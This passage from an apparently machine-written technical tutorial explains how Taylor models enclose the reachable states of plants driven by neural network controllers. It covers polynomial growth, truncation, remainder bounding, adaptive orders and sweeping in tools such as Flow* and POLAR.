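# Limiting the size of Taylor models in the verification of neural network controllers

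## Taylor models and the control loop they enclose

A neural network controller is a trained network that controls a machine by taking in measurements, such as position and speed, and outputting a command, such as a force or a steering angle. Engineers usually test these controllers by simulating the machine from many starting points and looking for failures, but this covers only the starting points they try. Formal verification aims to prove safety for every starting point, usually through reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the machine can reach within a fixed period. If that set contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe for that period.

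Several tools for nonlinear systems represent this set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. The polynomials grow with every step of the computation unless the tool removes terms, and whatever it removes widens the error interval. The main practical difficulty is keeping the polynomials small without making the error interval too wide.

### The closed loop

The plant is the machine being controlled. Its state $x$ is a vector of $n$ numbers that changes according to a differential equation $\dot x = f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the control input. The controller is a function $\kappa$ that the network computes. It reads the state at times $0, \delta_c, 2\delta_c, \ldots$, outputs $u_j = \kappa(x(j\delta_c))$, and holds that value until the next reading. Each period of length $\delta_c$ is a control step.

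*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small test case. The plant is $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = u x_2^2 - x_1$, and it starts somewhere in the box $x_1 \in [0.8, 0.9]$, $x_2 \in [0.5, 0.6]$, called the initial set $X_0$. The task is to prove that the network brings the plant from every point of $X_0$ into the goal region $x_1 \in [0, 0.2]$, $x_2 \in [0.05, 0.3]$.

If there is no noise or disturbance, and $f$ is smooth enough for the differential equation to have a unique solution, the starting state $x_0$ determines every later state. The function $\varphi(x_0, t)$ that gives the state at time $t$ is called the flow map. A formula for $\varphi$ would reduce verification to bounding that formula over $X_0$, but such a formula rarely exists for nonlinear plants.

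There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether such a loop can reach a given state. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *POLAR* that these loops are more expressive than two-counter machines, a very simple model of computation for which reachability is already undecidable. For the network alone, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verisig* that the question is decidable for networks built from the S-shaped sigmoid function if they have one hidden layer and their weights meet mild conditions. For deeper sigmoid networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true. The full loop is undecidable because it couples the network to a nonlinear plant over many control steps.

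Tools therefore compute a superset of the reachable states over a finite number of control steps. If this superset contains no unsafe states, the system is proven safe for those steps, but an overlap with an unsafe region is inconclusive because the system may never reach the states in the overlap. The superset's excess over the reachable states is called its conservatism, and too much of it makes a tool return "unknown" for a safe system.

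### From intervals to Taylor models

The simplest enclosure is an interval $[a, b]$, the set of real numbers from $a$ to $b$. Interval arithmetic defines the sum $[a,b] + [c,d]$ as $[a+c, b+d]$ and the product as the interval from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Ramon Moore built verified methods for differential equations on this arithmetic in the 1960s. It takes little computation, and a program can round outward to cover floating-point errors too.

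Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, a weakness called the dependency problem. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) gives the example $x/(1+x)$ for $x \in [1,2]$. The true range is $[1/2, 2/3]$, but interval arithmetic computes $[1,2]/[2,3] = [1/3, 1]$, which is four times as wide, because it lets $x$ be 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator.

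Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models, from the 1990s on, to reduce it. A Taylor model is a pair $(p, I)$. The first member is a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $k$, whose variables range over a box $D$; the second is an interval $I$. The pair encloses a function $f$ if

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

The number $k$ is the order, and $I$ is the remainder, which contains the difference between $f$ and $p$ over the box. A function with several components has one polynomial and one interval for each. Usually $p$ is the Taylor polynomial of $f$ at the middle of the box, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *POLAR-Express* that any polynomial approximation works as long as the remainder covers its error.

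By Taylor's theorem, the order-$k$ Taylor polynomial of $e^x$ around 0 has error $e^{\xi} x^{k+1}/(k+1)!$ for some $\xi$ between 0 and $x$. On $[-1, 1]$, the absolute error is therefore at most $e/(k+1)!$.

| Order | Polynomial | Remainder from Taylor's theorem | Largest true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 + x$ | $[-1.360, 1.360]$ | 0.718 |
| 2 | $1 + x + x^2/2$ | $[-0.454, 0.454]$ | 0.218 |
| 3 | $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6$ | $[-0.114, 0.114]$ | 0.052 |
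| 4 | $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + x^4/24$ | $[-0.023, 0.023]$ | 0.010 |

Going from order 1 to order 4 adds three coefficients and makes the remainder sixty times smaller. With several variables, it adds many more coefficients. The size of the domain matters just as much. On $[-0.1, 0.1]$ the order-2 remainder is below 0.0002, because the error scales with the third power of the distance from the centre. This is one reason a small initial set is much easier to verify than a large one.

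### Adding and multiplying

A tool never has the flow map to expand directly. It builds the enclosure piece by piece, out of Taylor models for simpler functions, and for that it needs arithmetic. Suppose $(p_f, I_f)$ encloses $f$ and $(p_g, I_g)$ encloses $g$ over the same box. For the sum, polynomials and remainders add separately:

$$(p_f + p_g,\; I_f + I_g).$$

The order-$k$ product takes more work. Its polynomial is $p_f \cdot p_g - r_k$, and its remainder is a sum of four intervals:

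$$I_f \cdot B(p_g) \;+\; I_f \cdot I_g \;+\; B(p_f) \cdot I_g \;+\; B(r_k).$$

Here $B(p)$ is an interval that contains the range of the polynomial $p$ over the box, and $r_k$ collects the terms of $p_f \cdot p_g$ with degree above $k$. The four parts of the remainder come from multiplying $f = p_f + a$ by $g = p_g + b$, where $a \in I_f$ and $b \in I_g$ are the errors. The term $a \cdot p_g$ is the error of $f$ scaled by $g$'s polynomial, and $I_f \cdot B(p_g)$ bounds it. Likewise, $B(p_f) \cdot I_g$ bounds the error of $g$ scaled by $f$'s polynomial. The interval $I_f \cdot I_g$ bounds the product of the two errors and is usually tiny. These three parts come from errors that $f$ and $g$ already had, while $B(r_k)$ bounds the new error from truncation, which removes all terms of degree above $k$.

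Neher and colleagues multiply order-2 Taylor models of $e^x$ and $\cos x$ on $[-\ln 2, \ln 2]$. They represent $e^x$ by $1 + x + x^2/2$ with remainder $[-0.112, 0.112]$, and $\cos x$ by $1 - x^2/2$ with remainder $[0, 0.010]$. The product of the polynomials is $1 + x - x^3/2 - x^4/4$, of which the order-2 model keeps only $1 + x$. The product's remainder adds up as follows.

| Part | Interval |
|---|---|
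| $I_f \cdot B(p_g)$ | $[-0.112, 0.112]$ |
| $B(p_f) \cdot I_g$ | $[0, 0.0194]$ |
| $I_f \cdot I_g$ | $[-0.0012, 0.0012]$ |
| $B(r_2)$ | $[-0.225, 0.167]$ |
| Sum | $[-0.339, 0.300]$ |

(The preprint prints $[-0.295, 0.485]$ because decimal points are misplaced in two of the parts.) Truncation accounts for more than half of the remainder's width. The true error in approximating $e^x \cos x$ by $1 + x$ ranges from about $-0.155$ to $0.078$, so the computed remainder is nearly three times as wide as necessary. Part of the excess comes from bounding each piece separately with interval arithmetic, which reintroduces the dependency problem.

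Repeated addition and multiplication also allow composition, which substitutes one Taylor model into another. The domain of the outer model must contain the whole range of the inner one. In an example from Neher and colleagues, substituting the model of $\cos x$ into the model of $e^x$ above gives the interval $[2.339, 2.662]$ at $x = 0$. This interval does not contain the correct value $e \approx 2.718$, because the model of $e^x$ is valid only up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ and $\cos 0 = 1$. Recomputing the remainder for $e^x$ on $[-1, 1]$ gives a wider, correct enclosure. In a control loop, a tool must therefore bound the state before it can choose an expansion for any function that takes the state as input.

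### Enclosing a function or only its range

A Taylor model of the reachable states has the starting state $x_0$ as its variable. It encloses the function $\varphi(x_0, t)$ for each $x_0$, so it bounds where each starting state ends up. An interval, a box or a polytope encloses only the set of all end states.

Ranges and functions give different results as soon as the controller reacts to the state. Take a one-dimensional plant whose next state is $x + u$, with $x_0 \in [-1, 1]$, and a network for which some tool has found the enclosure $u \in -0.9\,x_0 + [-0.05, 0.05]$. With ranges alone, $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $u$ in $[-0.95, 0.95]$, so the next state lies in $[-1.95, 1.95]$. This is almost twice as wide as the initial set, which makes the controller look useless. With functions of $x_0$, most of the state cancels against $-0.9\,x_0$, leaving $0.1\,x_0 + [-0.05, 0.05]$, which is within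 $[-0.15, 0.15]$. The controller therefore pulls the state toward zero. The range computation misses this because it allows a large positive $x$ to be paired with the command meant for a large negative one.

The same cancellation happens between state variables. Position and speed at a later time both depend on $x_0$, and representing them as polynomials in $x_0$ preserves that connection, which intervals would lose. Anything a tool moves into the remainder becomes a plain interval that no longer depends on $x_0$. If the remainder grows large enough, the whole computation degrades to interval arithmetic.

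Wang and colleagues sort the existing tools by this distinction. They put NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO on the range side, along with a baseline they assembled from the network verifier α,β-CROWN and the plant analyser Flow\*. Such tools can combine well-engineered methods for networks and for differential equations, and they often do well on simple problems, but their errors accumulate when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. Function enclosures handle these cases better but need more computation, since the tool has to carry multivariate polynomials through every step. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, combine Taylor models for the plant with zonotopes (images of a box under a linear map and a shift) for the network. They report that plain conversion between the two loses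 dependencies in every control cycle, until the accumulated error makes the result useless, and they propose a way of chaining them that avoids this.

Five tools matter most for what follows. The oldest, Flow\* (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2013), was built to enclose the behaviour of nonlinear hybrid systems, which switch between several differential equations. Verisig (2019) rewrites a sigmoid network as a hybrid system, combines it with the plant and passes the result to a solver such as Flow\*. Verisig 2.0 (2021) instead carries Taylor models directly through the network, neuron by neuron, and takes extra measures to limit the growth of their remainders. POLAR (2021) also works layer by layer, and it accepts activation functions with kinks. POLAR-Express (2023) is a faster successor that spreads the work over several processor threads.

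### One control step

At the start of control step $j$, the tool has a Taylor model $(p_j(x_0), I_j)$ for the current state. It first computes the network's output from this model, layer by layer. Each layer takes weighted sums, which the tool handles with Taylor model addition, and then applies an activation function, which the tool replaces with a polynomial that has its own remainder. The result is a Taylor model for the command $u_j$, also in the variable $x_0$, so it preserves how the command depends on the state.

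The tool then analyzes the plant. Because the controller holds its output $u$ constant during a control step, the tool treats $u$ as an additional state and solves $\dot x = f(x, u)$ together with $\dot u = 0$. It usually divides the control step into several shorter time steps and computes a flowpipe for each, which is a Taylor model in the initial state and time that encloses all trajectories over that time step.

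The polynomial part comes from the Picard operator, which takes a candidate solution $g$ and returns

$$P(g)(y, t) = y + \int_0^t f(g(y, s))\, ds,$$

where $y$ is the state at the beginning of the time step. The true solution is the one function that this operator leaves unchanged. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, demonstrate it on $\dot x = 1 + x^2$ at order 4. Starting from the constant guess $g_0 = y$ and dropping all terms above degree 4, they get

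$$g_1 = y + t + y^2 t, \qquad g_2 = y + t + y^2 t + y t^2 + \tfrac{1}{3} t^3,$$

and a further application returns $g_2$ again. An order-$k$ expansion never needs more than $k$ rounds.

The tool then guesses the remainder. It picks an interval $I$ and applies the Picard operator to the Taylor model $(g_2, I)$ with the arithmetic above, which gives a new remainder $J$. If $J$ lies inside $I$, the guess is valid. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám (2015), in *Flow\* 1.2*, briefly justify this by Schauder's fixed-point theorem. The continuous functions enclosed by $(g_2, I)$ form a convex set, and the operator maps that set into itself, so it must leave some function in the set fixed. That function is the unique solution. If $J$ does not lie inside $I$, the tool tries a larger guess or a shorter time step.

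In the example, for $y \in [0, 1/2]$ and $t \in [0, 0.2]$, evaluating the guess $[-1, 1]$ gives $[-0.6, 0.82]$. This result lies inside the guess, so both intervals are valid, and the tool can evaluate the smaller one to get a tighter interval. A second round gives about $[-0.19, 0.41]$, and further rounds settle near $[0, 0.03]$. The largest true error, calculated from this equation's exact solution $\tan(t + \arctan y)$, is about 0.009. A crude first guess therefore does little harm, although repeated refinement takes time. For general equations, this remainder evaluation is the slowest part of the integration loop in Flow\* 1.2.

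So far the flowpipe is a function of $y$, the state at the beginning of the time step. To connect it to the initial set, the tool substitutes the Taylor model of the current state for $y$ and the Taylor model of the command for $u$, which gives a Taylor model in $x_0$ and $t$. Setting $t$ to the end of the time step gives the starting model for the next step. After the last time step, the network receives the state again.

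This substitution preserves the dependence on $x_0$ over many control steps, but it also makes the method computationally demanding and fragile. Substituting polynomials into polynomials raises their degree and number of terms. The plant's dynamics may also rotate or stretch the old remainder, which is a box. Enclosing the rotated or skewed set in a new axis-aligned box introduces an error called the wrapping effect. The next step starts from this larger box, including its unreachable corners, so the error compounds.

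A calculation by Neher and colleagues makes both kinds of growth visible within two time steps. Their equations are $\dot u = v$, $\dot v = u^2$ (here $u$ is a state and there is no controller), with $u_0 = 1 + a$, $v_0 = -1 + b$ and $a, b \in [-0.05, 0.05]$. The order is 3 and the step 0.1. After one step the enclosure of $v$ is

$$-0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a^2 + [-0.000176,\, 0.000161],$$

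and after two steps it is

$$-0.835195 + 0.365277a + 1.03632b + 0.20201a^2 + 0.0202ab + 0.001b^2 + [-0.000332,\, 0.000325].$$

The remainder has about doubled, which is close to simple addition because the initial set had no remainder and each step contributes an error of similar size. Over longer runs, the error inherited from earlier steps also gets multiplied, and Neher and colleagues warn that without countermeasures the widths often grow exponentially and the integration breaks down early. The polynomial for $v$ has grown from two terms to four to six, the maximum for two variables up to degree 2.

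## Term growth and the degree limit

Substituting one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees. If each control step applies a map of degree $k$, the degree after $m$ steps can reach $k^m$. A cubic map reaches degree 9 after two steps and 59,049 after ten. The tools therefore truncate the polynomials at a fixed order.

### Counting terms

Degrees also multiply within a single control step, because POLAR composes the activation polynomials of successive layers, as Huang and colleagues describe. With cubic polynomials, two hidden layers and an activation function on the output, the command would already have degree 27 in the initial state.

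How many terms that means depends on the number of variables. A polynomial of degree at most $k$ in $N$ variables has up to $\binom{N+k}{k}$ terms. During a time step, the flowpipe of a plant with $n$ state variables is a polynomial in the $n$ coordinates of the initial set and in time, so $N = n+1$ and the limit is

$$\binom{n+1+k}{k}.$$

| State variables | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
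| 2 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 6 | 36 | 120 | 330 |
| 12 | 105 | 560 | 2,380 |

Each state variable has its own polynomial, so a plant with 12 state variables needs up to 28,560 coefficients at order 4. Fixing $t$ at the end of a time step leaves only the initial-state variables, which lowers the limits for $n = 12$ to 91, 455 and 1,820 terms per polynomial at orders 2, 3 and 4. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) uses this form for the reachable set at every step, with a vector of polynomials over all monomials of the initial state up to the chosen order. Without a degree limit, the degree-27 command above could have about 3.9 billion terms in 12 variables.

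These counts are worst cases. The Taylor polynomial of a single function is often sparse, but *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (Chen, 2015) observes that a long computation usually ends with a large polynomial anyway. At a fixed order $k$, the number of terms grows roughly like $n^k/k!$ in the number of variables $n$, which is steep but not exponential. *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016) points out that the growth becomes exponential in the worst case if the tool has to hold the precision constant as variables are added.

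Running time grows faster than the number of terms. Multiplying two polynomials with $s$ terms each takes up to $s^2$ coefficient products, one for each pair of terms. With 2,380 terms, that is 5.7 million products. A layer of 64 neurons with degree-4 activation polynomials needs 192 multiplications, though with somewhat fewer terms because time is not a variable inside the network. Most of this work produces terms that truncation will remove, because only 27,405 of the 5.7 million pairs have degrees that add up to 4 or less.

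Chen timed the effect on a jet engine model with two state variables, computing 100 flowpipes at three orders. A harder version of the model adds terms of degree 6 and 9 to the differential equation.

| Order | Possible terms | Jet engine | With added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 2.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 8 | 165 | 22.2 s | 234.1 s |
| 11 | 364 | 71.5 s | 1,531.9 s |

From order 5 to order 11, the number of possible terms grows 6.5-fold, and the square of that number grows 42-fold. The running time for the original model grows 33-fold, which is close to the growth of the square. For the harder model it grows 87-fold, probably because truncation removes fewer of the equation's high-degree terms at high orders.

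The largest polynomials in a control loop can be those that describe the plant over a single time step. The variables of this local expansion are the state at the start of the step, the control inputs and time. For a plant with 12 state variables and three inputs, that makes 16 variables and up to 153, 969 or 4,845 terms at orders 2, 3 and 4. At order 4, this is about twice the number in the flowpipe. There are fewer terms if the plant's equations couple only a few variables at a time.

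A tool could avoid nearly all of this growth by not tracking the initial state. The solver VNODE-LP uses polynomials in time alone, with intervals as coefficients, so an order-5 polynomial has six coefficients whatever the dimension. Chen compared it with Flow\* on a two-variable predator-prey model. From a single starting point, VNODE-LP was both faster and more accurate. From a box of half-width 0.05, it enclosed the prey population at time 4 in an interval of width 0.206 within a second, while Flow\* at order 5 took 8.9 seconds and gave a width of 0.077. From a box of half-width 0.1, Flow\* again took 8.9 seconds, but VNODE-LP failed even at its highest order, so a higher order in time did not make up for the missing terms in the initial state.

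*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) keeps only some of the quadratic terms. Its Taylor models always consist of a constant, a linear part, and the products of time with each variable. For 12 state variables, this gives 27 coefficients per component instead of the 105 in a full quadratic, because the models omit all products of two state variables. Curvature in the initial state therefore goes into the remainder.

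### A cubic controller over two steps

A plant with one state variable is small enough to follow truncation term by term. Let the next state be $x^+ = x + 0.5u$, let $x$ start in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, and suppose the controller is exactly $u = -x + x^3/3$, so that the network itself contributes no error. One control step gives

$$x_1 = 0.5x + \tfrac{1}{6}x^3.$$

Applying the same map to $x_1$ gives the state after two steps:

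$$x_2 = 0.25x + \tfrac{5}{48}x^3 + \tfrac{1}{48}x^5 + \tfrac{1}{144}x^7 + \tfrac{1}{1296}x^9.$$

| Term | Largest size on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |
|---|---|
| $0.25x$ | 0.125 |
| $\tfrac{5}{48}x^3$ | 0.013 |
| $\tfrac{1}{48}x^5$ | $6.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $\tfrac{1}{144}x^7$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| $\tfrac{1}{1296}x^9$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Truncating at order 3 leaves two terms and adds about $\pm 7.1 \times 10^{-4}$ to the remainder, which is half a percent of the range of $x_2$. Truncating at order 5 leaves three terms and adds about $\pm 5.6 \times 10^{-5}$, thirteen times less. These errors are small because the domain is small. If $x$ started in $[-1, 1]$, truncating at order 3 would add $\pm 0.029$, forty times as much as it does here.

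### Where the tools cut

Tools normally truncate during substitution instead of first writing out the full degree-9 polynomial. According to Chen, Flow\* substitutes Taylor models by putting the outer polynomial into Horner form, which pulls out common factors, and then truncating after each multiplication. In the example, where $y = 0.5x + x^3/6$ and the order is 3, the outer polynomial $0.5y + y^3/6$ becomes $y\,(0.5 + y^2/6)$.

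1. Squaring $y$ gives $x^2/4 + x^4/6 + x^6/36$. The tool keeps $x^2/4$ and bounds the rest by $[0, 0.0109]$.
2. Dividing by 6 and adding 0.5 gives $0.5 + x^2/24$ with remainder $[0, 0.0018]$.
3. Multiplying by $y$ gives $0.25x + \tfrac{5}{48}x^3 + \tfrac{1}{144}x^5$. The tool removes the last term, which adds $\pm 2.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The remainder from the previous line, multiplied by the range of $y$, adds $\pm 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$.

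The total is again $\pm 7.1 \times 10^{-4}$, and no intermediate polynomial had a degree above 6. The two results agree because every term here is positive for positive $x$, so all the errors peak at the same point. When terms have mixed signs, bounding the removed parts separately usually gives a wider remainder than bounding them together.

A tool faces a similar choice within a single product. Flow\* and POLAR define the truncated part $r_k$ as a polynomial, with like terms collected, and then bound it. Terms with opposite signs can cancel before the tool bounds them, but the tool has to compute all the terms it is about to discard. It could instead group each factor's terms by degree, bound each group, and multiply the bounds only for pairs of groups whose degrees add up to more than $k$. This avoids nearly all the coefficient products but loses the cancellation. *Reducing the truncation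 error in Taylor model multiplication* (2024) presents two new methods with a similar trade-off for INTLAB, a Matlab toolbox for verified computing. One is simple and fast, and the other is slower and more precise.

The tool can drop terms without bounding them during the Picard iteration, which produces the plant's local expansion. The polynomial is only a candidate at that stage, and the later remainder check covers whatever it leaves out. Chen truncates round $i$ at degree $i$, because later rounds supply the higher-degree terms. For the equations $\dot x = 1 + y$, $\dot y = -x^2$, the third round squares $x + s + ys$ and integrates over $s$ from 0 to $t$. This produces six terms, and truncation keeps only $x^2t$, $xt^2$ and $t^3/3$, which have degree 3 or less.

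Flow\* can also compute the time derivatives of the solution once, as formulas in the state, and reuse them at every time step. These formulas must not be truncated. For $\dot x = 2 + x^2$, the order-4 formula contains $x^5t^4$, a term of degree 9. If a time step starts from states around 1, the tool substitutes $x = 1 + 0.5y$, and that term contributes $t^4$, which belongs in an order-4 polynomial. Reuse saves time when the equation is simple. On the original jet engine at order 11, it reduced the running time from 71.5 to 47.3 seconds. With the added high-degree terms, the stored formulas became so large that the method took 1,607 seconds, slightly longer than repeating the Picard iteration at every step.

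To check the remainder, the tool evaluates the plant's equation with Taylor model arithmetic, which again truncates terms and bounds them. Integration over time raises degrees by one, so the tool removes the terms that would exceed the order and multiplies their bound by the length of the time step. In Chen's example $\dot x = \sin x$, with order 3, a time step of 0.02 and $x_0 \in [-1, 1]$, one round of refinement shrinks a guessed remainder of $\pm 0.1$ to $\pm 0.0079$ and a second round shrinks it to $\pm 0.0046$. Of this, $\pm 0.0034$ comes from two truncated terms in $x_0^3$. This part stays the same in every round, but a higher order can remove it.

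The polynomial part does not change between rounds, so the bounds on its truncated terms stay the same. Flow\* stores these bounds after the first round and computes only with intervals in later rounds. On the jet engine, this reduced the running time from 9.2 to 2.3 seconds at order 5 and from 312.6 to 47.3 seconds at order 11.

### Bounding what they cut

The exact range of a polynomial in many variables takes a lot of computation to find, so tools compute an interval that contains it. Chen uses $x - x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ to show how much this interval depends on the way the polynomial is written. The table adds the Bernstein form, described below.

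| Method | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| True range | $[-2, 0.25]$ |
| Interval arithmetic, term by term | $[-2, 1]$ |
| Horner form, $x(1-x)$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| Bernstein form of degree 2 | $[-2, 1]$ |
| Bernstein form of degree 4 | $[-2, 0.5]$ |

Horner form needs fewer operations than evaluating term by term and often gives tighter bounds, but in this example its bounds are looser. Polynomials in several variables also have many Horner forms, and finding the best one is difficult.

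The Bernstein form rewrites a polynomial as a weighted average of fixed coefficients. At every point of the domain the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the range lies between the smallest and the largest coefficient. Writing the same polynomial with a higher Bernstein degree tightens the bound but requires more coefficients. With $N$ variables and degree up to $d$ in each, there are $(d+1)^N$ coefficients. For 13 variables and $d = 4$ that is 1.2 billion, so the method suits polynomials in one or two variables. POLAR uses single-variable Bernstein polynomials to approximate activation functions.

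Flow\* has a faster method that works if every variable ranges over $[-1, 1]$. A non-constant monomial then has range $[0, 1]$ if all its exponents are even and $[-1, 1]$ otherwise. The tool multiplies these ranges by the coefficients and adds up the resulting intervals. Chen compared this method with Horner form on nine systems with two to nine variables. The Flow\* method took 27 to 38 percent less time on all of them, partly because converting a large polynomial to Horner form is slow, and it also gave slightly narrower enclosures.

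A more basic reason the variables need to be centred is that high-degree terms are reliably small only if the variables stay near zero. Chen multiplies the polynomials $-x + x^2$ and $1 + 2x - x^2$, each with remainder $[-0.1, 0.1]$, on $x \in [2, 4]$ at order 2. The truncated part is $3x^3 - x^4$, which interval arithmetic bounds by $[-232, 176]$, and the product's remainder has width 413. Substituting $x = 3 + y$ with $y \in [-1, 1]$ leaves both functions unchanged. The truncated part becomes $-9y^3 - y^4$, with bound $[-10, 9]$, and the remainder's width falls to 22.8.

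### Why a dropped term costs more later

Once a tool moves a term into the remainder, that term cannot cancel against other terms in later steps. In the cubic example, the plant computes $x + 0.5u$ and the controller's linear part is $-x$, so the loop halves small deviations. If the tool works at order 5 and keeps $x^5/48$, the third control step turns this term into $x^5/48 - x^5/96 = x^5/96$, plus a small contribution from the cubic part of the controller.

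At order 3, that term is inside the remainder $\pm 7.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The tool evaluates the controller on the Taylor model of the state, which gives the command a remainder of almost the same width. Then it adds $x$ and $0.5u$. Both remainders come from the same error, but plain intervals do not preserve this dependence, so their widths add. The result is 1.5 times as wide as before, although the actual error has halved. With the terms that the third step truncates, the remainder is $\pm 1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, while the largest true error is $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$.

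Each further control step multiplies the remainder by 1.5 again. Even if no step truncated anything further, the remainder would exceed the initial set's half-width of 0.5 after 17 more steps, when the real state is within about a millionth of zero. With order 5, the truncation error is thirteen times smaller, but the remainder would still exceed the half-width after 23 steps, six later than before.

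Remainders can also shrink. In Chen's example, an incoming remainder of $\pm 0.5$ leaves the time step as $\pm 0.25$, even though the step adds $\pm 0.1$, because the plant shrinks deviations more than fivefold. This damping comes from the plant's own dynamics, which act on the state directly. In the cubic example, the controller provides the damping, which reaches the state only through $u$, so the tool cannot apply it to errors stored as intervals. This matters most for plants that would be unstable on their own, which networks often control.

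### Fixed and adaptive orders

Raising the order can shrink the remainder considerably while adding few terms. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the order 3 Taylor model of $x_1e^{-x_2} + 2x_2\sin x_1$ on $[-1,1]^2$ has three terms and a remainder of $[-1, 1]$. Order 4 adds two terms and reduces the remainder to $[-0.1, 0.1]$. However, the accuracy of a given order varies along a trajectory, since the plant may behave almost linearly for a while and then turn sharply.

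The simplest setting in Flow\* is one fixed order for all variables and time steps. Users can also give each state variable its own order. In their 2013 paper on the tool, Chen and colleagues suggest order 1 for a variable that only measures time and higher orders for variables that change quickly.

With adaptive orders, the user sets a range of orders and a largest acceptable remainder for each time step. Flow\* starts each time step with an order one lower than in the previous step, or with the minimum if the order was already there, and tests whether the acceptable remainder is valid. If not, it raises the order by one and tests again, stopping if the order exceeds the maximum. When the variables have separate orders, it first raises the orders of only the variables whose remainders are too wide. If that is not enough, it raises the other orders too, because an error in one variable may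 come from another.

Chen tested these settings on three standard systems: the Brusselator, which models a chemical reaction, and the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems. The widths below are for the enclosure of the first state variable at the end of the run.

| System | Fixed order | One adaptive order | Separate adaptive orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | order 5: 15.9 s, width 0.0096 | orders 3–5: 5.4 s, width 0.0162 | 5.1 s, width 0.0173 |
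| Lorenz | order 8: 767.5 s, width 0.895 | orders 6–10: 436.6 s, width 1.123 | 403.5 s, width 1.125 |
| Rössler | order 7: 176.7 s, width 1.401 | orders 5–8: 49.8 s, width 1.576 | 44.5 s, width 1.608 |

A single adaptive order made the runs 1.8 to 3.5 times faster but the enclosures 12 to 69 percent wider. Chen calls the loss on the Brusselator small, which is fair relative to the values, but in a control loop the extra width would feed into every later step. Separate orders saved only a little more time, and Chen warns that they can do worse than a shared order if the state variables are strongly correlated. A neural network controller usually creates such correlations because it reads the whole state and acts on much of it, so separate orders probably help less in these loops.

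The 2013 paper reports larger savings on systems that switch between differential equations. One navigation problem took 567 seconds at a fixed order of 4 and 61 seconds with orders between 3 and 6. But the adaptive run also used a time step five times as long, so the order accounts for only part of the difference. That version of Flow\* could adapt either the order or the time step but not both, because many combinations can be equally good.

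### When a higher order stops helping

Adding terms to a Taylor polynomial improves it only where the Taylor series converges. The series converges only at points closer to the expansion point than the nearest pole, a point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. The activation function $\tanh$ has poles at $\pm i\pi/2$, so its series around 0 converges only for $|x| < \pi/2 \approx 1.57$. A neuron's input can easily fall outside this interval.

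| Order | Largest error of the Taylor polynomial on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | On $[-2, 2]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 0.00038 | 2.64 |
| 7 | 0.000039 | 4.27 |

Each additional term reduces the error tenfold on the narrow interval but increases it on the wide one, where by order 3 the polynomial is less accurate than the constant 0, whose error never exceeds 1. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises this as a general objection to current tools. According to the paper, every entrant in the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, has relied on Taylor expansions for the last five years. These expansions are hard to beat on a narrow enclosure, but their disc of convergence has to cover the whole enclosure and avoid every pole.

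The paper proposes Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole interval, while Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the centre. For $\cos 3x$ on $[-1, 1]$, Chen gives the order-4 Taylor polynomial $1 - 4.5x^2 + 3.375x^4$, which is off by 0.87 at the ends, and a Chebyshev interpolation of the same degree, $0.975 - 4.049x^2 + 2.105x^4$, whose error stays at or below about 0.025. Chen nevertheless kept Taylor polynomials in Flow\*. Multiplying polynomials in several variables is harder in the Chebyshev basis, and converting them back to ordinary powers at each step can lose precision.

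A higher order also does little to reduce errors that don't come from truncation, such as rounding errors and the usually much larger errors from disturbances. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ran Flow\* on a two-variable model of an enzyme reaction whose coefficients could vary over time by up to 0.0002, aiming to cover 10 time units. With order 6 and a time step of 0.02, the remainder blew up at time 4.44. With order 7 and a time step ten times shorter, the computation took 182 seconds and failed at time 4.51. The polynomial has variables for the initial state and time but none for the disturbances, so their effect enters the remainder at every step, whatever the order, and later steps magnify it.

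## Moving small terms into the remainder

A degree limit removes terms by degree, regardless of their size. In the two-step example from Neher and colleagues, the enclosure of $v$ included the quadratic terms $0.20201a^2 + 0.0202ab + 0.001b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ lie in $[-0.05, 0.05]$. These terms are at most about 0.0005, 0.00005 and 0.0000025. Order 2 keeps all three, while order 1 moves them into the remainder and makes it 93 percent wider, almost entirely because of the $a^2$ term.

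Sweeping moves terms whose size is below a threshold $\varepsilon$ into the remainder. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, it moves the terms in $ab$ and $b^2$ and keeps the one in $a^2$. The polynomial shrinks from six terms to four, and the remainder widens by 16 percent, from $[-0.000332, 0.000325]$ to about $[-0.000383, 0.000378]$.

### Testing a term

Flow\* combines sweeping with the degree limit. According to Chen, it sweeps the result of every Taylor model multiplication, using one threshold that the user sets.

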